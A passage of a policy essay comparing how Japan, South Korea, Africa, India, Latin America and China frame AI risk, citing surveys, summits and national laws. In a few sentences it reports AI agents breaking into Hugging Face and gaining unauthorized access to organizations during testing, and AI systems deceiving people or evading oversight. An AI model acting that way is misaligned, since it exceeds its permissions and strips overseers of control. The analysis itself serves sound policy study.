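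Later research has not settled the matter. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* (Diana, Kawahara and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments with 320 Dutch and Japanese participants. It concludes that the Japanese had more positive attitudes when asked directly, but not on an implicit test. However, the evidence for a difference when asked directly is weak. The overall difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance in both experiments, and nationality accounted for only about 2 percent of the variation. In the second experiment, the printed averages are almost identical, at 36.30 for the Japanese and 36.14 for the Dutch, with the Japanese very slightly more negative.

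Even overlapping teams have reached opposite results. In *Examining the Frankenstein Syndrome*, Syrdal, Dautenhahn and colleagues asked 335 people in Britain and Japan how they would feel about humanoid robots becoming widespread. The British were less negative than the Japanese, though they did not want robots to do work that called for empathy, care or independent decisions. In a later online survey, *Differences on Social Acceptance of Humanoid Robots between Japan and the UK*, Nomura, Syrdal and Dautenhahn found the British more negative.

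The questionnaires may also measure slightly different attitudes in different countries. In *The Frankenstein syndrome questionnaire*, Syrdal, Nomura and Dautenhahn found that the relationships between attitudes to humanoid robots were more structured in a Western sample than in a Japanese one.

### Control over AI or connection with it

Ge and colleagues tested a different cultural theory, about how people see themselves. According to this theory, European Americans tend to see themselves as independent individuals who act on their surroundings, so they should want to control AI. Chinese people tend to see themselves as connected to their surroundings, so they should be more willing to have AI influence them. The theory predicts that African Americans, who often combine both outlooks, will fall in between.

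The analysis of the main survey included 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people. None of the participants were Japanese, so applying the results to Japan means assuming that people in East Asian countries think alike. Each participant read about one future AI system, for use in the home, health, teamwork, education, wildlife conservation or manufacturing. They then rated how important it was for people to control what the system did and to feel a connection with it. They also chose between nine pairs of descriptions of an ideal AI, such as one with "little autonomy" and one with "autonomy".

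| Measure | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese | Variation explained by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control (1–5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 | 5% |
| Importance of connection (1–5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 | 17% |
| Preference for an AI with more influence (1–2) | 1.24 | 1.36 | 1.68 | 33% |

The groups differed much more over connection than over control. Chinese participants cared less about control than European Americans, but their average was still well above the middle of the scale. Differences in how the groups use rating scales are unlikely to explain the whole pattern. A habit of avoiding extreme answers could lower the Chinese score for control, but it would not move their score for connection further from the midpoint than the European American score.

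The answers about an ideal AI are more relevant to loss of control. Judging by the averages, 76 percent of Chinese participants preferred an AI with autonomy, compared with 28 percent of European Americans. About half of the Chinese participants chose an AI that "interacts with people on terms made by AI", compared with a fifth of each American group. These preferences would alarm someone worried about losing control of AI, although the participants were imagining systems that taught pupils or monitored endangered animals. They were not asked whether they would accept a powerful AI that nobody could switch off.

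The African American results also complicate any division between Western and non-Western cultures. African Americans and European Americans live under the same government and have access to the same films, but African Americans placed considerably more importance on connection with AI.

The samples were small and differed in ways other than culture. The Chinese participants were younger, and 70 percent were men. The cultural differences remained after Ge and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI, but other differences could still have affected the results. The survey measured what people said they wanted, which may not predict how they treat a real AI system.

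### Stories about AI in war

In *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2024) asked directly whether stories had influenced people's views. In December 2022 and January 2023, YouGov surveyed 508 people in France, 510 in India, 508 in Japan and 511 in the United States. Participants read descriptions of four kinds of story about AI in war, adapted from Cave and Dihal's list. In the "uprising" story, a malevolent superintelligence overthrows its creators. In the others, AI provides better weapons, raises questions about what it means to be human, or becomes a companion.

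Most people in all four countries knew these stories. The story about better weapons had influenced them most, and the uprising story came second everywhere except Japan, where few people said it had shaped their thinking. In Japan, 34 percent said that none of the four stories had influenced them, compared with 9 percent in India. This is the best evidence here for the cultural explanation, since the uprising story seems to matter less in Japan.

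But when Bode and colleagues asked what the four stories had overlooked, most Japanese participants who gave a substantive answer were negative or fearful about military AI, and only one was positive. In answer to another question, one person wrote that AI is dangerous "if it is not under human control", and another was scared of AI running out of control as in a film. People can evidently fear losing control of AI without being much influenced by stories of an uprising.

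India is the opposite case. More than a quarter of the Indian participants named works of popular culture, mostly films such as *Enthiran*, in which a robot turns on its maker. Yet they were the most positive of the four groups about AI in war. In a 2020 Ipsos poll that Bode and colleagues cite, 56 percent of Indians supported autonomous weapons, while 59 percent of the Japanese opposed them. If uprising stories were the main cause of fear, we would expect more opposition in India than in Japan.

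The survey has limits as a test of culture. Bode and colleagues interpreted the written answers without a statistical analysis, so they report no effect sizes. The Japanese participants also expressed far more uncertainty than the others. When asked to explain how popular culture had affected their views on regulation, 76 percent said they didn't know, compared with 42 percent of Americans. This might reflect ignorance of the subject, reluctance to give strong opinions or difficulty with a demanding question. Some Japanese participants also objected to war itself, so their fear of military AI may come more from Japan's postwar pacifism than from beliefs about machines.

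### Liking robots and expecting to survive them

Even if all these studies had found that the Japanese love robots, that would not show that they consider extinction unlikely. A woman in Osaka might talk to her robot dog every evening and still expect a much more powerful AI system to kill everyone, while a man in Texas might hate robots and think this prospect ridiculous. To judge the risk of extinction, they would have to consider how capable AI could become, whether it might pursue the wrong goals and whether people could stop it, and their feelings about robots have little bearing on these questions.

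Wanting a connection with AI is a third attitude, and it could coexist with either view of extinction. It might even increase the danger, because people who want AI to be an autonomous companion may give it more freedom and gradually lose control of it, even if no machine seizes control. Ge and colleagues' Chinese participants may therefore have been less worried about AI, more exposed to its risks, or both.

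A rough calculation suggests that national differences in attitudes to robots could have little effect on beliefs about extinction. In MacDorman and colleagues' survey, the correlation between nationality and preferring robots to people was about 0.18. If that preference has a correlation of 0.3 with thinking extinction unlikely within each country, and nationality affects beliefs about extinction only through it, then nationality's correlation with those beliefs is 0.3 × 0.18, or about 0.05. Nationality would then account for about 0.3 percent of the variation in those beliefs, far too little for most polls to detect.

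Culture could also affect these beliefs directly. Someone who has seen many films about machine takeovers may find a real one easier to imagine, whatever they think of robots. Researchers could test this by asking people about takeover or extinction, but they seldom do. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found that artificial general intelligence was "almost absent" from the empirical ones. Only 6.0 percent of the studies covered Japan and 5.6 percent South Korea. The robot questionnaire that Bartneck and colleagues used includes a statement that robots will dominate society, but they published only averages for groups of statements.

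Attitudes to robots can be a poor predictor of concern about AI. Diana and colleagues cite earlier research in which Japanese participants viewed robots more favorably than Koreans did, yet in Pew's poll the Japanese were more concerned about AI than South Koreans were. The two findings come from different samples and dates.

The comparison also does not fit the religious explanation well. More than a quarter of South Koreans are Christian, compared with about 1 percent of Japanese people. If Genesis makes people uneasy about AI, we would expect more concern in South Korea than in Japan. But Pew asked about AI in daily life rather than extinction, and the countries differ in many other ways. Comparing Christians with non-Christians within South Korea would be a better test.

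The AI Impacts survey comes closest to direct evidence. Researchers educated in Asia rated the risk of extinction at least as high as those educated in the West did, but the published figures do not show Japan or South Korea separately.

### Researchers and governments in Japan and South Korea

Some Japanese researchers are planning for the possibility that people might lose control of AI. Hiroshi Yamakawa, an AI researcher in Tokyo, promotes the study of "post-singularity symbiosis", which is about how humanity could survive and live well if AI became far more capable than people and they could not control it. This work starts from the same loss of control that worries Western researchers, although the word "symbiosis" might suggest the world of Astro Boy.

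Yamakawa's approach differs from much Western work mainly in the remedy it proposes. Researchers who expect to keep control of AI will concentrate on oversight and off switches, while those who expect to lose it have more reason to ask what might lead a superior AI to tolerate or help people. The two approaches can complement each other. Tokyo also has the AI Alignment Network, which works on making AI systems follow human intentions.

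The Japanese government has endorsed warnings about loss of control without making extinction a prominent theme. As chair of the G7, a group of rich democracies, Japan led the group's 2023 talks on AI, known as the Hiroshima AI Process. The resulting code of conduct tells developers of advanced AI to consider whether their models could copy themselves, train other models or help people make weapons. It does not mention human extinction. Seven governments and the European Union agreed on the text, so it shows what Japan was willing to support, but not how worried its officials were.

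South Korea's official position is similar. In May 2024 it co-hosted an AI summit in Seoul with Britain, where ministers from 27 countries, including Japan and South Korea, warned of severe risks from AI that could evade human oversight or replicate without permission. Japan and South Korea also set up AI safety institutes that year, before either had passed its AI law. Both governments therefore recognized loss of control as a risk, even though their publics were less concerned about AI than Americans were.

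The clearest difference at the summit was between companies. Sixteen AI developers promised to define the level at which severe risks from their models would become intolerable. They included two South Korean companies, Samsung and the internet company Naver, but no Japanese ones. A month later, Naver published a safety framework that focused on two risks, misuse and loss of control. The summit's organizers mainly wanted commitments from developers of the most advanced models, and Japan had few such developers, so the absence of Japanese companies doesn't show that they were unconcerned.

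## Africa, India and Latin America: the objection that extinction talk neglects present harm

African, Indian and Latin American critics of extinction talk generally agree that AI is dangerous, but they object to how people in rich countries rank the dangers. Their objection combines four independent claims: that extinction talk draws attention from present-day harms, that it presents catastrophe as something new, that it lets rich countries and their companies write the rules, and that it means asking poor countries to give up growth.

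*Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) sets out a theory that later critics could draw on. Shakir Mohamed, who is South African, and William Isaac worked at the AI company DeepMind, and Marie-Therese Png at Oxford. They use the term "coloniality" for the colonial patterns of power that survived after the colonies became independent, and argue that vulnerable peoples still suffer most of the harm from innovation. One of their examples is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that tested its tools during elections in Nigeria and Kenya, where data protection was weaker than in Britain. Among other remedies, they propose "reverse tutelage", in which people at the center of power learn from people at its edges.

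The paper appeared three years before the 2023 extinction statement, so it is not a reply to it. It is about foresight, or how to anticipate what a technology will do, which could include AI escaping human control as well as AI discriminating against people. The claim that worrying about loss of control makes discrimination worse is separate.

### Distraction

In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Timnit Gebru, an Ethiopian-born computer scientist working in the United States, and three co-authors replied that it was dangerous to let fantasies of an AI apocalypse distract people from real problems such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power.

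A Kenyan version of this objection is more conciliatory. *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) calls worries about AI that deceives people or escapes human control "legitimate". Liz Orembo, who works at the think tank Research ICT Africa and sits on the technical committee for Kenya's AI policy, objects that official testers measure what a model can do in the laboratory but rarely what happens after deployment. For example, the UN's scientific panel on AI reported that machines had mistranslated "antibiotics" as "insecticides". A model could pass every test for bioweapons and deception and still make that mistake in a clinic if nobody had tested it in the patient's language.

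Orembo also describes some of these ordinary harms as "existential" because they slowly destroy livelihoods. Bostrom uses the word differently. A credit-scoring system that shuts informal workers out of finance can ruin a family without threatening humanity's survival, and people who use the word in different senses can easily misunderstand each other.

The distraction claim is true only if extinction talk causes the neglect of present harms, and critics often assume that it does. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs one version of the argument, in which talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, which then distract from real harms. Both steps are doubtful. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment and for much of the worry. More investment in AI also wouldn't necessarily reduce attention to its harms, since widely used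 products attract more scrutiny.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in total in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. Participants then reported how much they worried about different risks.

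The catastrophe headlines raised participants' concern about catastrophe without lowering their concern about immediate harms. If attention were a fixed quantity, concern about immediate harms should have fallen. Participants were also much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones, as AI researchers were in the surveys described earlier.

This is good evidence against distraction among American and British readers, but Hoes and Gilardi did not sample Africa, India or Latin America, and a few headlines can't reproduce the effect of months of news. Their experiments also measured concern, and people can worry more about one risk without worrying less about another. A regulator with ten inspectors who assigns two to loss of control, however, has only eight left for everything else. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, likewise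 concludes that the result weighs against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It contrasts the experiments with the work of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

There is less evidence about institutions, and it is mixed. Existential risk was a minor subject in the 27-country news count, so it can't have displaced much other coverage there. But an official body did set aside a present-day harm in February 2025, when the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The government's stated priorities were national security and crime, so extinction talk may have had little to do with the change. A better test would track the budgets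 of research funders and regulators before and after they took up existential risk, and compare them with those of similar bodies that never did.

The two kinds of work can also help each other. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that harms from today's systems may magnify other existential risks. *The AI safety conversation is missing 1.4 billion people*, by a Nigerian organizer, describes one way this could happen, in which governments with weak regulators adopt AI surveillance and meaningful human oversight gradually erodes, without any superintelligence. If so, strengthening an African data-protection authority would reduce both kinds of risk. The overlap is only partial, because a right to appeal an automated welfare decision, though worth having, would not stop a model from disabling its own shutdown script.

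*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies to a *Nature* editorial calling for less talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday" by asking why people shouldn't care about both extinction risk and present harm. Orembo could agree and still object that safety institutes have so far funded work on extinction risk far more than work on present harm.

### Catastrophes that have already happened

In *The Ends of the World* (2017), the Brazilian philosopher Déborah Danowski and anthropologist Eduardo Viveiros de Castro argue that for the native peoples of the Americas the world ended five centuries ago. By one widely cited estimate, about nine-tenths of them died within little more than a century of Columbus's arrival. The book is about climate change, but the argument also applies to AI. People who describe an AI catastrophe as humanity's first encounter with the end of the world treat the end of other people's worlds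 as a lesser event. Bostrom did so explicitly when he classed the annihilation of Indian nations as a "local" disaster.

This seems right as a criticism of how people tell the story, but it isn't a reason to think extinction unlikely. The survivors' descendants would die along with everyone else, and a people that has already lost most of its members has at least as much reason as any other to fear losing the rest.

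The history of the European conquest of the Americas may even make the danger from AI easier to believe, because it shows what can happen when a society meets newcomers who have more powerful technology and little interest in its welfare. Most of the victims died of diseases that the Europeans carried unintentionally, which is closer to Bostrom's machine that destroys people in the course of a calculation than to a robot uprising. The analogy is loose, since the Europeans were human and wanted land and labor, and nobody knows whether an AI system would want anything comparable.

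The argument matters in practice for deciding how large a disaster must be before it counts. Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026) compare several definitions in *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* and propose their own. Most of the team work at the ILINA Program in Nairobi or the University of Cape Town.

| Source of the definition | Harm to people | Or economic damage |
|---|---|---|
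| Anthropic's safety policy | Thousands of deaths | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI's safety framework | Death or grave injury of thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| California's law on frontier AI | Death or serious injury of more than 50 | More than $1 billion |
| New York's law on frontier AI | Death or serious injury of 100 | At least $1 billion |
| Ireri and colleagues | Grave injury or death of thousands | 5 percent of a country's GDP |

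Kenya's economy produces somewhat more than $100 billion a year. An AI failure that wiped out a full year of Kenyan output without killing anyone would not meet the companies' economic thresholds, though Kenyans would remember it for generations. By the African team's definition, a loss of 5 percent of output would be enough, which for Kenya is somewhat more than $5 billion. For the United States, 5 percent is well over a trillion dollars, several times the companies' figure. A relative threshold reflects how much a loss matters to the society that suffers it, which Bostrom's categories do not, but it still concerns disasters far short of extinction.

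### Who writes the rules

Data on AI models and investment support the critics who complain about rule-setting. *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance* (LaForge, 2024) introduces a paper by an American think tank and Brazil's Igarapé Institute. Of the 109 most important machine-learning models at the time, 101 came from the United States, Western Europe or China. American AI companies had attracted $335 billion in private capital over a decade, about 30 times as much as Indian ones.

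At the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026, delegates from poorer countries concentrated on this imbalance. According to Orembo, a Pakistani delegate said that a small group of countries and companies was writing the safety standards. Costa Rica's science minister said that when a few countries hold the infrastructure, they also hold most of the evidence about its risks. A country that cannot test an imported system has to trust tests designed for other countries' languages and institutions.

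Funding for AI risk research has sometimes reinforced the imbalance. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* cites a 2023 hiring round in which Open Philanthropy, by far the field's leading funder, preferred governance candidates who specialized in the United States, the European Union, Britain or China.

It is harder to show that extinction talk causes the imbalance. Rich countries also dominate decisions about trade and finance, where extinction isn't part of the debate. The clearest recent threat to African access to AI was justified on national security grounds. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a rule that would have required export licenses for the weights (the numbers that make a trained model work) of the most advanced AI models. Brookings' *Is open-access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries?* notes that the rule exempted 18 close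 American allies, none of them African. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May.

A focus on extinction does favor a small group of countries in one way. If the main danger comes from training the most powerful models, only the few countries that train them need to agree. GovAI's *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* lists this argument among the reasons that rich countries might prefer to talk among themselves, along with the fact that small groups of similar countries can move faster. But if the main danger comes from how people use AI, every country that uses it has relevant knowledge.

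The ILINA paper *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* replies that even someone who cares only about catastrophe should want more countries involved. It argues that countries such as India could host the supercomputers or data centers that train dangerous models, and that workers there could rate the models' answers to teach them how to behave. Developers there could also modify a powerful model after a company released it openly. India's national program had built 18 supercomputers by 2023, though frontier training now needs far more computing power than those machines had. Encode Justice (2025), a youth organization, adds that companies can exploit gaps between countries' rules, and that a treaty looks more legitimate if the countries it affects helped write it.

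African critics often respond to their exclusion by asking for more safety research rather than less. Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025) complains that the continent has no institute dedicated to AI safety. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* proposes one, along with tests in at least 25 African languages and a yearly African Union forum. Orembo wants a regional institute under the African Union because few of the continent's 54 countries could afford their own. These critics accept the goal of AI safety but dispute who decides what it includes.

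### Growth and slumber

Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, made the growth argument in 2026 when he said, "Our slumber worries me more than AI". He was ranking two dangers, and his remark is compatible with any view of how likely AI is to escape control. For a country with widespread poverty, missing out on a new technology is a familiar and nearly certain loss.

He made the same argument in his other speeches that year. ENA's *Ethiopia Sets Sight on AI Leadership in Africa* (2026), from the state news agency, reports that Abiy told the African Union summit in February that the continent could lead in the "age of intelligence". In October, at a summit with Russia, he said that African institutions should decide how AI tools use Africans' data, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia* (2026). His government also talks about risks. In ENA's *Ethiopia Leads AU Push to Harness AI for Peace*, the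 foreign minister, Gedion Timothewos, warns of disinformation, cybercrime and terrorists who misuse AI, and calls for urgent regulation. Both men want Africa to adopt AI, and neither dwells on machines that escape control in these speeches.

Whether caution would slow Ethiopia's growth much depends on what people want to restrict. The American company heads who called for a slowdown in September 2026 were talking about the most advanced models. A month earlier, the World Bank had advised Ethiopia to adopt and adapt existing AI before pursuing frontier ambitions, according to *World Bank Tells Ethiopia to Adopt and Adapt AI* (Whitehead, 2026). The Bank named weak digital infrastructure and a shortage of skills as the obstacles. A pause in frontier training would not remove these obstacles, but Ethiopian farmers and hospitals could still use every model that already exists. The pause would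 slow growth later, since progress at the frontier eventually makes useful models cheaper for everyone. Strict limits on using or sharing AI would slow it much sooner.

There is also reason to doubt that more powerful AI would make poor countries richer. Many of them have grown by offering cheap labor for manufacturing and, more recently, for call centers and computer services. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* that companies in rich countries may bring this work home and automate it. The gains from AI would then go mostly to the countries that build it. If this is right, the growth argument supports caution about frontier AI as much as it opposes it. Their forecast is no more speculative than the hope that AI will let poor countries skip stages of development.

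Climate negotiations suggest how the argument might influence international rules. Developing countries long maintained that cutting emissions would hold back their growth, and the 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding targets only for richer countries. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* uses this history to ask what would happen if countries of the Global South came to see highly capable AI as crucial to their development. They could presumably resist limits on it with similar success. Their sense of unfairness has some basis in both cases, because richer countries propose restraint after taking the lead.

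The growth argument also conflicts with the colonial one, and no single "Latin American objection" covers the region's views. Danowski and Viveiros de Castro doubt that growth and technology will rescue everyone. Brazil's government is more hopeful. It chaired and hosted the July 2025 summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, whose leaders called AI a "milestone opportunity" for development in their statement. Brazilian public opinion is also hard to sum up, because the Pew and Public First polls differ. The Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a Spanish-language research group, has studied advanced AI alongside threats such as pandemics and nuclear winter.

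### The BRICS declaration and its Indian critic

On September 12, 2026, four days after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, BRICS leaders adopted a joint declaration in New Delhi. The group now includes Ethiopia as well as Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. The leaders recognized that AI presents "immense opportunities" for economic growth and sustainable development (Zhang, 2026, *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi*). They also asked for "greater and more meaningful participation" by developing countries in global decisions (El Ciudadano, 2026, *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)*).

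India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, told the summit that the Global South was "in the back row of decision making" and called for an equal part in setting international rules for AI, as reported in The Pioneer's *BRICS adopts New Delhi Declaration as Modi seeks stronger Global South role* (2026).

Two days later, The Irish Times' *AI might kill us all but we want it* (2026) contrasted Western fear with the hopes of China and others. The contrast is too sharp. China had just endorsed the declaration, which was hopeful but also called for safety and acknowledged risks. On the day the article appeared, China's standards committee TC260 released version 3.0 of its safety framework, an alarming text.

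BRICS works by consensus, so any member can block a declaration, and the text is a poor guide to what each government fears. It contained no limit on frontier AI development. Most members may have opposed one, a single member may have, or nobody may have raised the subject.

The omission drew criticism in India. Mithun MK wrote in *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not* (*The Pioneer*, 2026) that the leaders had discussed how societies could adopt AI while the people building it were calling its development reckless. He allowed "room for scepticism" about human extinction and thought no government should base policy on one researcher's worst forecast. His argument relied on events that had already happened, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and three cases in which Anthropic's models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations during testing.

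Mithun MK wanted India to seek a temporary pacing agreement with the United States, China and other leading states. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies, and governments would agree in advance on which capabilities would trigger more tests or a halt. He shared the fear that a pause could protect American and Chinese companies' lead, so he also called for wider access to AI, public computing power and systems in local languages. His proposal shows that someone can take the growth objection seriously and still support restraint.

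His own government disagreed, at least in public. India had hosted a global AI summit that February but, by his account, had never argued that some technical progress might need to slow. Indian columnists were also divided, with Samrat X and Sharma on one side and Prasannarajan on the other.

### Exposure without control

Researchers at the ILINA Program have developed the fullest African case for taking extreme risks seriously. They start from the premise that countries that don't build advanced AI will still live with its effects. Abungu and colleagues use Myanmar to show how quickly this can happen. The share of people there with internet access rose from less than 1 percent in 2011 to about 44 percent by 2020. In those years, people used foreign social media platforms, which Myanmar had no part in designing, to spread hate speech that worsened ethnic violence.

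They then describe six ways highly capable AI could interact with existing weaknesses. Besides causing loss of work, AI could make wars more destructive, help authoritarian governments last longer, manipulate people on a new scale and further marginalize local cultures. The sixth is that developers still have no reliable way to make the most advanced systems act on good values, which could lead to great loss of life and possibly human extinction. The danger from war is easy to see in Africa, which had around 31 conflicts involving states in 2020 and more than 50 between non-state groups in 2017.

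Ireri and colleagues make the reasoning more precise by treating risk as the intersection of hazard, vulnerability and exposure. Suppose the same AI-assisted cyberattack shuts down the electricity grid in two countries for a week. The hazard is identical, but hospitals in the first country have generators and fuel. Many in the second have neither, so far more people die there. A safety test that examines only what the model can do would give the same result for both countries.

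This argument applies only to disasters that leave survivors. If AI killed everyone, generators would make no difference, and Kenyans would be no more at risk than Canadians. Africans have the same reason as anyone else to worry about extinction, with the added grievance that they have little say over whether companies take the risk.

The same team also asked whether AI might come to pursue the wrong goals in a distinctively African way and concluded that it probably would not. They expect African conditions to reveal failures that could happen anywhere, through distributional shift, in which a system meets situations unlike those in its training. For instance, an AI system that learned to manage a steady power supply might behave strangely on a grid that fails every day. Their view bears directly on whether the fear is Western-centric in content, and it gives a reason to test AI in more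 places.

ILINA's agreement with Western researchers isn't fully independent, as with the Chinese researchers who have written with Hinton and Bengio. Cecil Abungu, who coordinates the program, is also affiliated with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and his papers draw on much of the same literature. But another African organization, the Global Center on AI Governance, has also raised the subject. Its *How Should Africa Respond to the Growing Power of Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (2025) treats the loss of human control as an open question that Africans should help to debate. African governments have mostly left that debate to researchers, judging by the strategies and speeches that Iluobe and Selvan coded.

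## Do differences in framing change policy?

African leaders tend to stress growth when they talk about AI, while Chinese officials stress control and some American scientists and company heads stress the risk of extinction. These differences matter for policy only if they affect what governments do.

To show that a framing changed a policy, a researcher has to establish that the framing came first. A minister who has already decided to restrict chip exports might start talking about dangerous AI to defend the decision, in which case the policy produced the framing. The researcher also has to show how the framing influenced the policy, for example through an adviser who signed a public warning and later drafted a rule.

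Even then, something else might have led to the same policy. A government may avoid strict rules to protect its AI companies or to keep up with a rival country. Another may regulate AI early because it already has a regulator with enough staff. These causes often occur together. The United States has prominent warnings about extinction, the largest AI companies and a rivalry with China, so it is hard to separate their effects by comparing it with other countries. Tracing how a single decision was made is often more informative.

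### China's AI safety institute

Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) traced one such decision in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents, they studied the China AI Safety and Development Association, which its founders present as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes.

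In May 2023 several leading Chinese academics signed the extinction statement. In October some of China's best-known AI scientists signed a letter in Oxford calling for coordinated action on uncontrolled AI development. In November China attended the AI summit at Bletchley Park and signed the declaration, after Britain had invited it despite controversy in Britain. Britain and the United States announced their safety institutes there, which gave Chinese experts a model to copy.

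At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panelists welcomed the idea of a Chinese institute. A month later, the Communist Party's leaders adopted the goal of an "AI safety supervision and regulation system". Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then seem to have competed for the role, until the association appeared in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris summit. Singer and colleagues conclude that the statement and the Bletchley summit helped make AI safety a legitimate priority in China, though it ranked below economic growth.

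The route from framing to policy is unusually clear in China because the same people warn about AI risk and advise the government. Zeng Yi signed the extinction statement, sits on a national committee on AI governance, and in September 2024 showed the United Nations a slide that mentioned a Chinese safety network. Xue Lan, who co-wrote the warning about extreme risks with Hinton and Bengio, advises China's State Council.

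Chinese scientists had been worried about catastrophic risks since the late 2010s, and in 2021 an advisory body that Xue chaired called for AI to remain under human control. The 2023 statement therefore, at most, raised the standing of people in China who already had these concerns.

There is also a strong rival explanation, as Singer and colleagues think the party supported the association mainly to gain a part in global discussions of AI. The association's design fits this explanation. In mid-2025 its main job was to represent China abroad, and it showed few signs of doing the kind of model testing that the British and American institutes do. Leaders who mainly feared a catastrophe would presumably have wanted an institute that ran tests.

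France and India both announced institutes in January 2025, and neither mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to control. Like China, they probably wanted a say in international discussions of AI. That motive can explain why a country founds an institute, but not why China's concentrates on catastrophic risks. The convictions of the people who built the Chinese institute explain that better. Framing seems to have influenced what the institute works on more than China's decision to found it.

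The association has since had some influence at home. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese AI companies promised to test their models for safety. In July 2025, the association held a session where companies updated those promises, according to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. Five more companies joined, and the new text covers the misuse of AI in "frontier fields". All the promises are voluntary.

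### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The international summits began with catastrophic risk and moved away from it.

| Summit | Title | What governments agreed | New promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | 28 countries and the EU warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | First two safety institutes; an international scientific report |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | 27 countries and the EU backed safety, innovation and inclusivity, and named severe risks | 16 developers to define intolerable risks |
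| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | A statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, without the United States and Britain | Funding for AI in the public interest |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | More than 80 countries, including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed a declaration on spreading AI's benefits | Voluntary work on access, usage data and tests in more languages |

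New hosts explain the changes in the AI summits' titles and agendas better than new governments or new arguments do. Britain chose to focus on the gravest risks from the most capable systems. South Korea added innovation and inclusivity while Joe Biden was still president and Britain was co-host. France had settled on the title "AI Action Summit" before Donald Trump won the November 2024 election, so it was not responding to a new American government.

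The new American government helps explain who signed. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and the United States rejected the statement. Britain also rejected it, but partly for the opposite reason, complaining that it did not adequately address national security. Both governments endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later, so they had not turned against such texts in general.

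New arguments about the danger explain very little, because the evidence for it was getting stronger. Singer and colleagues describe the evidence for catastrophic risks in 2025 as inconclusive but growing, with documented cases of AI systems deceiving people or getting around oversight. The first full International AI Safety Report came out less than two weeks before the Paris summit. But economic arguments had become stronger too. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivaled American ones, which gave other governments more reason to fear falling behind.

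The summits' new titles may have had some effect on policy, since the institutes that France and India announced fit the later agenda better than the first one. But the main result of the Seoul summit survived the change. Developers promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, in which they say how they will test their models and what they will do if the models become too dangerous. The European Union, California and New York all wrote similar frameworks into their rules after the Paris summit, when the summits had moved on to other subjects.

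### Framing beside binding law

If framing determined policy, governments that stress loss of control would have the strictest rules on it. The table compares seven jurisdictions, with Kenya as the African example.

| Jurisdiction | Main official framing | Main rules | Legal duties on loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Innovation and the race with China | No comprehensive federal law; state laws in California and New York | In those states only |
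| European Union | Product safety and fundamental rights, plus "systemic risk" | AI Act, with duties for developers of the most capable models since August 2025 | Yes |
| China | Development under human control | Binding rules for public chatbots since 2023; guidelines for AI agents since May 2026 | Mostly in guidance |
| Japan | Adoption and research | AI promotion law of 2025, without penalties | No |
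| South Korea | Competitiveness and trust | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | A general duty to manage risks from the largest models |
| India | Development and access | Voluntary guidelines of 2025; binding labels for AI-generated media since February 2026 | No |
| Kenya | Development, with near-term harms | AI strategy of 2025; data protection law of 2019 | No |

How a country frames AI risk corresponds only loosely to how it regulates AI. The best-known warnings about extinction come from the United States, which, Zhang and colleagues note, still had no comprehensive federal AI law in mid-2026. The European Union justifies its law mainly by other concerns, yet its rules on the most capable models are among the strictest. Japan and South Korea frame AI risk similarly, and people in both countries worry less than Americans do, but of the two, only South Korea wrote a safety duty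 for the largest models into law.

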